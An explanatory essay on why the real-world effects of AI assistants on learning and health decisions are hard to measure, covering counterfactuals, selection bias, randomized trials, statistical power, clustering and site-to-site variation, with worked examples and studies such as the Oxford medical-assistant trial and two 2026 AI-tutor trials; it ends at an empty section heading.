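# Why Measuring the Real-World Effects of AI Assistants on People Is So Difficult

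## What does it mean to measure an assistant's effect on people?

AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, are general-purpose systems that run on language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. More than a billion people use them for advice, writing, study, work and companionship. Developers constantly test the underlying models on tasks such as exam questions and programming, but researchers know far less about how assistants affect their users. For most groups of people, it is unclear whether students who study with an assistant end up knowing more, or whether patients who consult one make better decisions. The methods for finding out come from medicine, economics and education, and they start from a definition of what an effect is.

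Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave that definition a standard form, drawing on earlier work by the statistician Donald Rubin. His example is a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the usual one, and then takes a test. The effect of the new programme on the child is the score the child would get after it minus the score the same child would get after the usual one. But the child lives through the year only once, so nobody can observe both scores. Holland called this the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". The missing score is the counterfactual, what would have happened to the same person otherwise.

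On this definition, an effect is always relative to some alternative. An assistant may help a student compared with no help but make no difference compared with a search engine, and both findings would be correct.

### Ten students and an exam

Suppose ten students can each study for a term with or without an AI assistant, and then all take an exam without it. The table uses invented numbers to show the score each student would get in either case. No real researcher could have both scores for the same student.

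| Student | Score without the assistant | Score with the assistant | Effect | Chooses to use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 85 | 80 | −5 | yes |
| Ben | 80 | 78 | −2 | yes |
| Chloe | 76 | 70 | −6 | yes |
| David | 72 | 73 | +1 | yes |
| Elif | 67 | 64 | −3 | yes |
| Farid | 64 | 60 | −4 | no |
| Grace | 60 | 62 | +2 | no |
| Hugo | 56 | 50 | −6 | no |
| Ines | 52 | 49 | −3 | no |
| Jonas | 48 | 44 | −4 | no |
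| Average | 66 | 63 | −3 | |

The assistant lowers scores by 3 points on average, although David and Grace gain a little. But if the students choose for themselves whether to use it, a researcher who compares users with non-users will see an apparent gain of 17 points. The five users, who happen to be the stronger students, average 73 with the assistant, and the five non-users average 56 without it.

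The comparison gets the sign wrong because the users would have done better anyway. Without the assistant they would have averaged 76, which is 20 points above the non-users. The naive difference always splits into these two parts:

naive difference = average effect on the users + the users' head start

or, in this class, 17 = −3 + 20. Statisticians call the head start selection bias. It can just as well run the other way: if struggling students are the ones who turn to an assistant, a helpful assistant will look harmful. Nor does it go away when people choose wisely. The econometrics textbook Causal Inference: The Mixtape has an example with ten cancer patients and a doctor who somehow knows which of two treatments suits each of them. Surgery adds 0.6 years of life on average compared with chemotherapy, yet the patients who get surgery live 0.4 years less than the others, precisely because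 the doctor has sorted everyone correctly.

Random assignment ensures that a student's characteristics don't influence whether they get the assistant. There are 252 ways to pick five students out of ten. If a lottery chooses among them, every student is equally likely to land in either group, and the difference between the groups, averaged over all 252 possible draws, is exactly −3, the average effect. The lottery doesn't reveal any individual's effect, but it lets researchers estimate the average. This works because the average effect equals the average outcome with the assistant minus the average outcome without it, and different students can supply the two averages.

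A single random draw can still give a misleading result. If Ada, David, Elif, Hugo and Jonas get the assistant, the difference is −4.2, close to the true effect. If Ada, Ben, Elif, Farid and Ines get it instead, the difference is +3.8. With ten students, the typical error is about 8 points, far larger than the effect. With 1,000 students whose scores vary as much as these, it is about 0.8. Randomization replaces a bias that more data would not remove with chance error, which shrinks as the study grows.

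### How large, how certain, and for whom

A three-point difference on one exam may be large or small, so researchers usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. The ten scores without the assistant have a standard deviation of about 12.3 points, so the effect size is −0.24 SD. This lets researchers compare trials that use different tests, though it does not make the tests equally good.

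A confidence interval gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. If the trial with 1,000 students found an effect of −3 points, its 95% interval would run from roughly −4.5 to −1.5 points, or −0.37 to −0.12 SD. Researchers could be fairly certain that the assistant did harm, but much less certain how much.

Real trials often produce intervals too wide to settle whether an assistant helped. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomized trial at 16 primary care facilities in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers treated 9,691 patients. About half of the officers had help from a language model inside the patient record system. Treatment failed within 14 days for slightly more patients in the group with the model (2.2%) than in the other (2.0%), but after statistical adjustment the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the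 model. The interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08, which is anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase. The trial therefore could not distinguish a useful benefit from none, and it does not prove that the model made no difference. Rare outcomes need very large trials. The 1954 test of the Salk polio vaccine had about 200,000 children in each group, but only 33 vaccinated children and 115 in the placebo group caught polio, as *Causal Inference: The Mixtape* recounts.

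When a lottery decides who gets access to an assistant, some of the students who get access may not use it. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 students receive an account, 300 of them use it, and nobody else can get one. If using the assistant lowers those 300 students' scores by 3 points on average, the average for all 500 falls by only 1.8. This average effect of being offered the tool is called the effect of assignment, or intent-to-treat effect. Dividing −1.8 by 0.6, the share of students who took up the offer, gives −3, which is the effect of use on those who use the tool because they were offered it. This calculation is valid only if the offer has no effect on students who ignore their accounts. A school deciding whether to buy licences needs the effect of assignment, since some of its students will ignore the tool too. A student about to start using the assistant cares more about the effect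 of use. Comparing the 300 users directly with everyone else would measure neither effect, because it would reintroduce selection bias.

Even a large trial with sound random assignment can go wrong in other ways. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts who run uplift studies, which are trials of how access to an AI system changes what people can do. It groups the problems they reported under three kinds of validity.

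Internal validity concerns whether the thing under test caused the difference between the groups. If students in the comparison group secretly use a chatbot on their phones, the two groups become more alike and the measured difference shrinks, however carefully the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

External validity is whether a study's result holds for other people, places, products and times. A trial of one version of an assistant, with participants who already use AI every day, may be a poor guide to how a later version affects beginners.

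Construct validity, which is easy to overlook, concerns whether the treatment and the measures represent what the study claims to study. If the students had kept the assistant open during the exam, their marks might have risen while their knowledge fell, and a study that reported "better learning" would have measured how well they performed with the assistant's help. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can similarly raise scores through fluent or wordy prose without improving the skill the scores should reflect.

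### The model, the person and the passage of time

Much of the confusion about what assistants do comes from mixing up three questions: what a model can do, what people achieve with it, and what using it does to them over time. Schwartz and Waters (2026) make a similar division in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, and compare the kinds of evidence to laboratory results, medical case reports and long-term surveillance of a population's health.

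Tests of what a model can do are the most common because they are cheap and quick to run without human participants. For example, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a consumer product that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and collected 960 recommendations. ChatGPT Health recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but for 52% of the emergencies it advised less urgent care than the patient needed. This result is a legitimate warning, but it doesn't show how many people would describe their symptoms as fully as the clinicians did, or would follow the advice. The score also depends partly on how the tester asks. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) compared exam-style prompts with patient-style messages on several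 newer models, and traced some of the measured failures to the exam format.

Measuring how an assistant affects people over time requires another comparison. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) consider a doctor who makes many decisions with the help of an algorithm. The immediate effect is the difference the algorithm makes the first time the doctor sees its advice. The habituation effect is the further change once the doctor has grown used to it, whether through better judgment of when to trust it or through complacency. The total effect at that point is the sum of the two. For example, a tool could improve accuracy by 5 percentage points on the first day, then lose 7 to complacency, leaving the doctor 2 points less accurate than without it. The skilling effect is the difference between a doctor who has had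 the tool and loses it and a doctor who never had it. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance they reviewed, only 51 dealt with this kind of adaptation at all.

### When people ask the model themselves

The gap between what a model can do and what people achieve with it is clearest in a preregistered trial, whose researchers fixed the design and analysis in advance. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults and gave each one or two of ten written medical scenarios, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to choose what to do on a five-step scale, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for every scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

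Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers collected 600 responses per group. They also gave the full text of the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model simulating the patient. The control group's scores come from *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, heise's news report on the trial.

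| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | 47% | about 43% |
| Simulated patients using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a model were not detectably better at choosing a course of action than people who used a search engine. They were worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. The study's internal validity looks sound, because the 101 people who dropped out partway through the scenarios came in similar numbers from every group.

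Information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they acted on the model's answer. Alone, the models named a relevant condition in more than 90% of cases. In conversation with participants they did so in only 66% to 73%, which suggests that many people left out something important. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 opened with only part of the relevant information, and the rest came out later in just 7 of those. On average a model mentioned 2.2 possible conditions, of which about a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

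Judging by the trial, one cannot estimate how well people will do with a model by testing it alone and subtracting a typical loss for human error. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 questions from medical licensing exams about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with people's results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% where people scored below 20%. Simulated patients were little better at predicting people's results. Across scenarios, their success in choosing a course of action was only weakly related to that of real participants, and their success in naming conditions was unrelated. The models' ranking also changed when people used them. Command R+ was the weakest of the three at naming conditions alone, but it mentioned a relevant one in conversation at least as often as the others.

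Ute Schmid, a professor at the University of Bamberg whom heise quotes, finds the figure for the models alone somewhat misleading, since people with expertise had probably written the queries. Her point is fair, and it is also why the figure cannot replace a trial with people. A patient at home does not have a complete and orderly description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the gap between what the patient has and such a description the "preformulation gap", and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis after the referral letter and the history already matched the final one in 66 cases.

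People can still benefit from using a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model found the correct diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. Both the cases and the participants differed from those in the Oxford trial, so we cannot tell which difference mattered more. But medical students presumably know better than the Oxford participants what to tell the model and which of its suggestions to believe.

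The trial by Bean and colleagues also has limits. Its participants read about symptoms instead of having them, and a single sitting cannot show the effects of regular use. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024 and published in February 2026. Newer models have since superseded all three that they tested, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate for today's assistants. The researchers expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but leave open whether real users would benefit. A model that asked better questions might close much of the gap, but finding out would require another trial with people.

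This delay is common. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, mapped 11,628 publications on language models in medicine. Only 84, or 0.7%, were randomized trials, and the median trial had tested a model released 21 months earlier. They attribute this more to researchers choosing older models than to the slowness of trials, although only 22 of the trials named a model still under development. That explanation doesn't fit the Oxford trial well, because its models were current when it began and nearly 16 months passed between the last conversation and publication.

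Education researchers have long worked under the same conditions. A textbook or tutoring programme works only through what teachers and pupils do with it, so an expert's review of the material cannot replace a classroom trial. Researchers have run hundreds of these trials.

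## Why did many large education trials end without a clear answer?

Two organisations have run some of the most careful trials in education. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity founded in 2011, tests programmes in English schools. The National Center for Education Evaluation and Regional Assistance (NCEE), a US federal body, tests them in American schools. Both choose programmes that already look promising, fix the measures and the analysis in advance, pay independent evaluators and publish every result. An EEF trial costs about £500,000.

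Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2019), in *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative*, reviewed 141 of these trials, with 1.2 million pupils in total and a median of 2,386 per trial. The programmes raised attainment by an average of 0.06 SD. Earlier research had led people to expect far more. A well-known synthesis of over 800 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) had put the average effect at 0.40 SD. For comparison, reading scores in the United States rise by about 0.23 SD between the fifth and sixth grades. Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*, also found a small median effect on learning, 0.10 SD, in randomized trials from low- and middle-income countries.

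A small effect can be clear if researchers measure it precisely, but the confidence intervals in the 141 trials were 0.30 SD wide on average. An interval that wide around the average effect runs from −0.09 to 0.21 SD, or from a small loss to nearly a year's progress in reading. Only 32 of the trials found a statistically significant benefit, meaning that the whole 95% interval lay above zero, and four found significant harm.

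### When a trial is uninformative

Lortie-Forgues and Inglis call a trial uninformative if its results fit both a programme that works and one that does nothing. They identified these trials by calculating a Bayes factor for each trial, which is the probability of the data if the programme works divided by their probability if it has no effect. By a common convention, a value above 3, meaning the data are more than three times as probable if the programme works, is evidence that it works. A value below 1/3 is evidence that it doesn't, and anything in between is too weak to support either conclusion.

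The calculation depends on how large an effect we assume a working programme would have. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis assumed an effect between zero and roughly 0.4 SD, with smaller effects more likely. Four of the EEF's trials show how the test works.

| Programme | Pupils | Estimated effect in SD (95% interval) | Bayes factor | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, Doing, Talking Science | 1,513 | 0.22 (0.10 to 0.34) | 274 | evidence of a benefit |
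| Teacher Observation | 14,100 | −0.01 (−0.09 to 0.07) | 0.16 | evidence of no effect |
| Chess in Primary Schools | 4,009 | 0.01 (−0.15 to 0.17) | 0.41 | uninformative |
| Maths Champions | 628 | 0.10 (−0.14 to 0.34) | 1.01 | uninformative |

The estimates for teacher observation and chess are almost the same, but only the first is precise enough to suggest that the programme made no difference. A head teacher who read that chess lessons had "no significant effect" on maths could easily miss that the chess estimate is less precise.

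Of the 141 trials, 40% were uninformative, 38% favoured no effect and 23% favoured a benefit. The 40% is a corrected figure; the paper first reported 57%. The share depends on what effects working programmes are assumed to have, and it ranges from 35% to 79% under the alternative assumptions in the paper's supplement. The 40% is probably too low, because assuming typical effects about half as large as Lortie-Forgues and Inglis did is closer to what the trials found, and it raises the share to 58%.

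*Experimental education research* (Sims, Anders and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis to EEF trials published up to 2025, using 207 estimates from 119 trials, and found no appreciable gain in precision. The typical interval was 2.4 times the typical effect. An estimate in the middle of the range is statistically indistinguishable from one at the 10th or the 70th percentile, so chance would determine much of the order in a ranking of programmes. Even a comparatively good result can remain in doubt. In a trial with about 25,000 pupils, Embedding Formative Assessment, which trains teachers to check during lessons what pupils have understood, raised attainment by an estimated 0.10 SD, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.21.

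### Weak programmes or weak trials?

Many of the programmes may not work, because the research behind them was unreliable. Only 0.13% of articles in leading education journals report replications, so a mistaken finding can go uncorrected long enough for someone to build a programme on it. Helping Handwriting Shine, eight weeks of exercises in fine motor control, may be an example. Its designers reasoned that children who write more fluently can pay more attention to what they are writing. As Sims and colleagues point out, two trials detected no effect on the children's writing speed or the quality of their writing, so the programme seems to have failed at the first step, which was to make them more fluent.

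A programme based on a sound idea can also have little effect if schools adopt it half-heartedly or its developers haven't finished designing it. EEF trials under favourable conditions had an average effect of 0.05 SD, compared with 0.01 SD for those under ordinary conditions.

Or the programmes may work, but the trials could not detect the benefit. The EEF tested whether financial incentives motivate pupils by looking at their grades in national exams, which depend on much else besides motivation. Programmes tend to have smaller effects on broad tests like these than on tests of exactly what they teach. The samples looked large but were too small to detect such effects reliably. If a programme's true effect was 0.06 standard deviations, the average trial had a 23% chance of finding a statistically significant result. Only nine of the 141 trials had at least an 80% chance.

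These explanations are compatible, and Lortie-Forgues and Inglis do not choose between them. But the design of the trials must be at least part of the answer, because weak ideas and poor delivery can explain small effects but not wide intervals. A large enough trial gives a narrow interval even for a useless programme. The results also varied by more than chance alone would produce, so not every programme can have been useless.

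Camilla Nevill, the EEF's head of evaluation, replied on its behalf in *How do we make EEF trials as informative as possible?* She accepts that effects are smaller than people had thought and harder to detect, and that some early programmes needed more development before a trial. But she objects to the word "uninformative". Trials usually compare a programme with normal teaching, so a finding of no difference may mean that both worked equally well, which would be useful for a school to know if one is cheaper. The trials also collect information on costs, delivery and what the comparison schools were doing.

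Nevill is right that "no better than what teachers already do" is a very different finding from "useless". But to show that two approaches work equally well, a trial needs a narrow interval around zero. The result of the chess lessons trial, for example, is compatible with anything from a loss of 0.15 SD to a gain of 0.17 SD relative to normal practice.

Her other argument is about cost, since she calculates that a trial able to detect an effect of 0.05 SD would need more than 800 schools. The EEF could then test far fewer programmes, and the developers might not be able to deliver theirs well in so many places at once. She would rather run several moderate trials of similar approaches and combine the results. Combining trials does improve precision. The average effect across all 141 trials has an interval of only 0.04 to 0.08 SD. But that average covers everything from phonics to school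 breakfasts, and a school has to decide about one programme at a time.

### When a small effect is worth having

Nevill also doubts that effects below 0.05 SD are always worth detecting, since they may justify the price of a cheap programme but not an expensive one. Psychologists often call an effect of 0.2 SD small and one of 0.8 SD large, but those labels come from a few tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly on undergraduates. Across 747 randomized trials of education programmes that used standardized tests, the median effect was 0.10 SD, and an effect of 0.20 SD would rank in roughly the top third.

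In one American study, free school breakfasts for all pupils raised maths scores by 0.09 standard deviations (SD) and cost roughly $50 to $200 per pupil a year. Intensive individual tutoring in Chicago raised maths scores by 0.23 SD among the pupils who took it up, but cost more than $2,500 per pupil. Each gain of 0.01 SD therefore cost over $100 per pupil with tutoring, compared with about $6 to $22 with breakfasts. Breakfasts are also easier to provide everywhere because schools don't have to find and train tutors.

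As with the breakfasts, even a small effect of AI assistants on learning, such as a gain or loss of 0.05 SD, would matter in total, because an extra user costs little and very many people use them. Effects this small are also the hardest to measure.

### How many people a trial needs

Researchers calculate the required sample using the standard error, which is the typical size of an estimate's chance error. At the usual 5% level, a result is significant if the estimate is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. They generally also want 80% power, which is an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the estimate would fall short of significance about half the time, so the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or about 2.8 standard errors in total.

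Suppose that N people are split evenly into two groups, and that scores are measured in standard deviations. Each group's average then has a variance of 2/N. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 4/N, and its square root, 2/√N, is the standard error. This gives

smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 2/√N

A trial with 110 people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.53 SD or larger. The number of people needed quadruples each time the effect halves, so detecting an effect of 0.06 SD takes (5.6/0.06)², or about 8,700 people.

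All this assumes that each person is randomly assigned individually. This is rarely possible in schools, because a teacher cannot easily teach half a class by a new method, and pupils share what they are given. Researchers therefore tend to assign whole classes or schools. But pupils in the same class have the same teacher and often similar backgrounds, so each additional classmate adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere would.

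The intraclass correlation measures how alike they are. It is the share of the total variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. If it is 0, pupils in the same class are no more alike than any others. If it is 1, all the pupils in a class have the same score, and testing 25 of them is no better than testing one. Assigning whole classes multiplies the required sample by

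1 + (class size − 1) × intraclass correlation

For classes of 25 and an intraclass correlation of 0.15, this is 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6.

| True effect | People needed if assigned individually | People needed if assigned in classes of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 SD | 125 | 580 |
| 0.20 SD | 780 | 3,600 |
| 0.10 SD | 3,100 | 14,400 |
| 0.06 SD | 8,700 | 40,000 |

The 40,000 pupils in the last row would fill 1,600 classes. Testing more pupils in each class hardly helps. With 50 pupils per class, the trial would still need about 1,450 classes, and nearly 73,000 pupils. This is how a trial with 25,000 pupils can end without a clear answer. The trial of Embedding Formative Assessment assigned whole schools, and its estimate was about as precise as one from 1,300 pupils assigned individually.

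Researchers can reduce these numbers by accounting for pupils' earlier test scores. If those scores predict half of the variation in the final scores, both between and within classes, the required sample halves. Nevill's figure of 800 schools already allows for this.

Clustering also affects trials of AI outside schools. In the Kenyan trial of a language model for clinical officers, each officer treated about 94 patients. If differences between officers accounted for only 1% of the variation in outcomes, a trial like this would need nearly twice as many patients as one that assigned each patient separately.

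### Small trials of AI assistants

Most trials of AI are far smaller than the education trials. In interviews with experts, Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies, which had between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants. The median was 110, and only three studies had more than 1,000. A study of 110 people that randomly assigns individuals and measures outcomes as scores could reliably detect only effects above half a standard deviation.

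Some effects of AI are that large. In the rheumatology trial, for example, 68 participants were enough to detect the improvement in medical students' diagnoses. People's performance can change a great deal while they have access to an assistant, but there is much less reason to expect such large effects on what they know or how they feel months later. If those effects are similar in size to the effects of education programmes, a trial with 110 people will almost always miss them.

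A non-significant result from a trial of this size therefore does not show that an assistant is harmless. Suppose 110 students take part, half of them using an assistant, and both groups get the same average score in the final exam. The 95% confidence interval for the assistant's effect runs from −0.37 to 0.37 SD. By the American figures above, the assistant could be setting students back by more than a year's progress in reading even though the researchers found no significant effect.

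A clear answer is even harder to get when few participants succeed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to eight weeks of laboratory work with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people with the models completed the main sequence of tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The success rate with the models was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to more than doubling it.

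Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 40.4% with the models and 18.8% without, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group. Experts and experienced forecasters also overestimated success, predicting 27% and 12%. The tasks were far harder for beginners than anyone had thought, and with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was underpowered, but they still conclude in the abstract that the models "did not substantially increase" completion, a stronger claim than the interval for the main outcome supports.

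Small trials that do find a significant effect tend to exaggerate it. Suppose an assistant really improves learning by 0.06 SD, and 1,000 research teams each test it on 110 people. The standard error is 0.19 SD, so an estimate has to reach 0.37 SD, about six times the real effect, to count as significant. About 50 teams will report a significant benefit and about 11 a significant harm. These significant estimates will average about 0.45 SD in size, more than seven times the real effect. Even if every team does its work perfectly, readers, journals or funders who pay attention only to the significant results will overestimate the size of the effect.

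Promising results from large education trials also tend to overstate the true effect, though less severely than those from small trials. Sims, Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying “promising trials bias” in randomized controlled trials in education*, examined 22 trials whose results the EEF had considered promising. For each, they took a plausible true effect from other research, simulated many repetitions of the trial with its actual standard error, and kept only the repetitions that would have counted as promising. On average, these overstated the effect by 52% or more, so a reported gain of 0.15 SD might really be about 0.10. The exact figure depends on the true effects they assumed. They also found that trials of this size were unlikely to make a harmful programme look helpful, whereas nearly one in five significant results has the wrong sign in the imaginary trials with 110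 people.

Published effects are smaller in larger trials, which fits this account. In the 747 education trials, the median effect was 0.24 SD in samples of up to 100 pupils and 0.03 SD in samples of more than 2,000. Exaggeration in small trials is probably not the only reason, since they more often test intensive programmes that would be too expensive to give to thousands of pupils.

Inflated results also distort later studies, because researchers use published effects to decide how many participants they need. *A chain as strong as its strongest link?* (Gelman, 2023) describes a "feedback loop of bad studies", in which overestimates lead researchers to run trials that they believe have 80% power when the real figure may be nearer 6%. A trial with 110 people has about 6% power to detect an effect of 0.06 SD.

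## Why does a similar tool help in one setting and harm in another?

The true effect of a tool can vary between people, places and versions of the product, which researchers call heterogeneity. Unlike chance error, this variation does not shrink as a trial grows, so a school cannot tell from even a precise average how the tool will affect its own pupils.

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor to 1,000 schools. Its true effect averages 0.10 SD, a typical figure for education programmes, and varies between schools with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter of them lie below zero, because zero is two thirds of a standard deviation below the average. The tutor raises learning overall, yet it harms pupils in about 250 schools. For the next school that buys it, the effect could plausibly lie anywhere in this range:

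0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.15, or −0.19 to 0.39 SD

Statisticians call this a prediction interval. The confidence interval for the average effect is much narrower. A trial in 100 of these schools, with 200 pupils in each, would put the average between about 0.06 and 0.14 SD. The company could truthfully advertise that result, but it would badly mislead a head teacher who took it as the range for her own school.

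Counting the schools with negative results is a poor way to measure how much the true effect varies. With 200 pupils, each school's estimate has a standard error of 0.14 SD. If every school really gained exactly 0.10 SD, an average of 24 of the 100 estimates would still be negative. With the variation assumed above, the figure would be only slightly higher, at 31. Researchers therefore need many sites and a statistical model that separates true variation from chance.

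Weiss, Bloom and colleagues (2016), in *How Much Do the Effects of Education and Training Programs Vary*, applied such a model to 15 large trials of programmes from preschool to job training. Each trial had between nine and almost 300 sites and randomly assigned individuals within each site. The model treats each site's true effect as the overall average plus a deviation, and estimates the standard deviation of those deviations. Weiss and colleagues point out that a programme whose effects vary widely and unpredictably can be a risky choice for a local decision-maker even when its average effect is positive.

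A programme's effect can vary with the people it serves, its surroundings, and the treatment contrast, which is the difference between what people receive with the programme and what they would have received without it. The treatment contrast alone can determine whether the effect is positive or negative. Suppose an hour with an AI tutor adds two points to a pupil's test score in any school. Replacing an ordinary lesson with the tutor would then raise scores by one point in a school where the lesson adds one point, but lower them by one point in a school where the lesson adds three.

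### The conditions a cause needs

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright offers a more general explanation of why a programme can work in one place and fail in another. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), she and Jeremy Hardie argue that a programme almost never produces its effect alone. It needs certain local conditions, which they call support factors. A successful trial shows that these conditions held for at least some of the participants, but not what they were. One of Cartwright's examples is a project that taught mothers in Bangladesh how to feed their children better. A similar project had succeeded in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, but the Bangladeshi one achieved little. In many of the households, mothers-in-law decided who ate what, and men did the shopping.

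People can easily find a missing support factor after a failure, so a fair test of this explanation has to name the factors in advance. Yeager, Hanselman and colleagues (2019) did this in *A national experiment reveals where a growth mindset improves achievement*. They tested an online course, less than an hour long, that teaches teenagers that intellectual abilities can grow. A research company recruited 65 schools to represent American public high schools, and the researchers randomly assigned students within each school. Among 6,320 lower-achieving students, the course raised average grades by 0.10 points on a four-point scale, or 0.11 SD.

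The course's effect on students' beliefs did not vary detectably between schools, but its effect on their grades did, with an estimated standard deviation of 0.09 grade points. By the same calculation as before, the effect in a new school could range from −0.08 to 0.28 grade points, and the course would lower grades in about one school in eight.

Yeager and colleagues had predicted that the course would do little in the weakest schools, which might not offer enough good teaching for motivated students to use, or in the strongest, which might already prevent failure. They also expected it to work better where other students liked a challenge, which they measured with a maths task. The course did have smaller effects in high-achieving schools, and it worked better where students sought out challenges, though the interval for this difference only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.21). They found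 no sign that it helped less in the weakest schools than in average ones, but they could not estimate its effect in the weakest schools precisely.

Cartwright's account fits these results fairly well. The course changed minds equally everywhere but improved grades only where other conditions allowed it to. Identifying those conditions is harder, since even the people who knew the course best had expectations about the weakest schools that were wrong, or at least unconfirmed. The researchers also did not assign students' attitudes to schools at random, so schools whose students like a challenge may differ in other ways that matter.

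A missing support factor can explain why a tool has no effect, but not, on its own, why it causes harm. The tool might cause harm by replacing a better activity, for example, or by leading people to put in less effort.

### Two AI tutors with opposite results

Two randomized trials from 2026 seem to show an AI tutor helping in one setting and doing harm in another. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone, with 1,763 students aged 13 or older in 48 maths classes. Google ran the trial with Fab AI, which led the evaluation. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half the classes to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's assistant Gemini that mostly responds with guiding questions and gave direct solutions in only 2.1% of its messages.

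The teachers were central to the programme. For eight weeks, they used Gemini in half their maths lessons, or 90 minutes a week. They set each lesson's goals and wrote the students' opening prompts. Students then worked in pairs on a shared device, one typing while the other took notes, and the class discussed what it had learned. All the teachers, including those of the comparison classes, had attended the same day of training before the random assignment. Each school also had a monitor, who charged the devices and dealt with technical problems. As a result, 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for.

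An outside firm, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classes had used Gemini. The Gemini classes scored 0.26 SD higher (interval 0.03 to 0.49). Google equates this gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. On the same scale, the lower end of the interval would be about two months of progress.

Stronger students gained the most. The effect was about 0.20 standard deviations (SD) larger for each additional SD in a student's starting score. If this relationship is linear, a student who started one SD above average gained about 0.45 SD, and one who started one SD below gained only about 0.06 SD. Google suspects that the weaker students gained less because they had less motivation, weaker reading skills and less experience with computers. Each of these would be a support factor that differs between classmates.

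The other trial took place at the University of Maryland, whose provost wanted evidence before giving a study assistant to all 40,000 students. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement*, randomly assigned 30 instructors, with 2,379 undergraduates, to teach with or without the assistant for one semester. They randomized within groups of instructors who taught the same or similar courses. The assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o and drew its answers from course materials the instructors selected.

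Where the researchers could compare sections of the same course, access to the assistant lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website, such as discussion posts, quizzes and submitted assignments, by 0.90 SD. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, reports that grades fell by 0.29 SD across all courses, which is not significant at the 5% level. The estimated loss was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university as for other students.

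These results are hard to interpret because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, and about 40% of those used it for a single session. If access lowered grades only among students who used the assistant, their grades would have to fall by about 2.5 SD (0.37 divided by 0.15), enough to move an average student to the bottom 1% of the class. Their participation would have to fall by 6 SD, and neither drop is believable.

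Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that so little use should have an effect close to zero, and that readers could reasonably dismiss the findings for this reason alone. If the effects are real, something other than use of the assistant must have caused them. For instance, students whose instructor introduced an official assistant might have concluded that they could leave more of their work to AI, and then turned to other products. Or the instructors with the assistant may have been stricter markers. With only 30 instructors, a few unusual ones could shift the result considerably, even after a fair lottery.

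The university's provost, Jennifer King Rice, who co-wrote the paper, told Inside Higher Ed that the study had produced no clear findings (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). The university is still holding back the wider release. Her reading of the evidence seems sensible. The trial gives good reason to doubt that switching on an assistant will help students by itself, but only weak evidence that using one harms them.

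### Setting is only one of the differences

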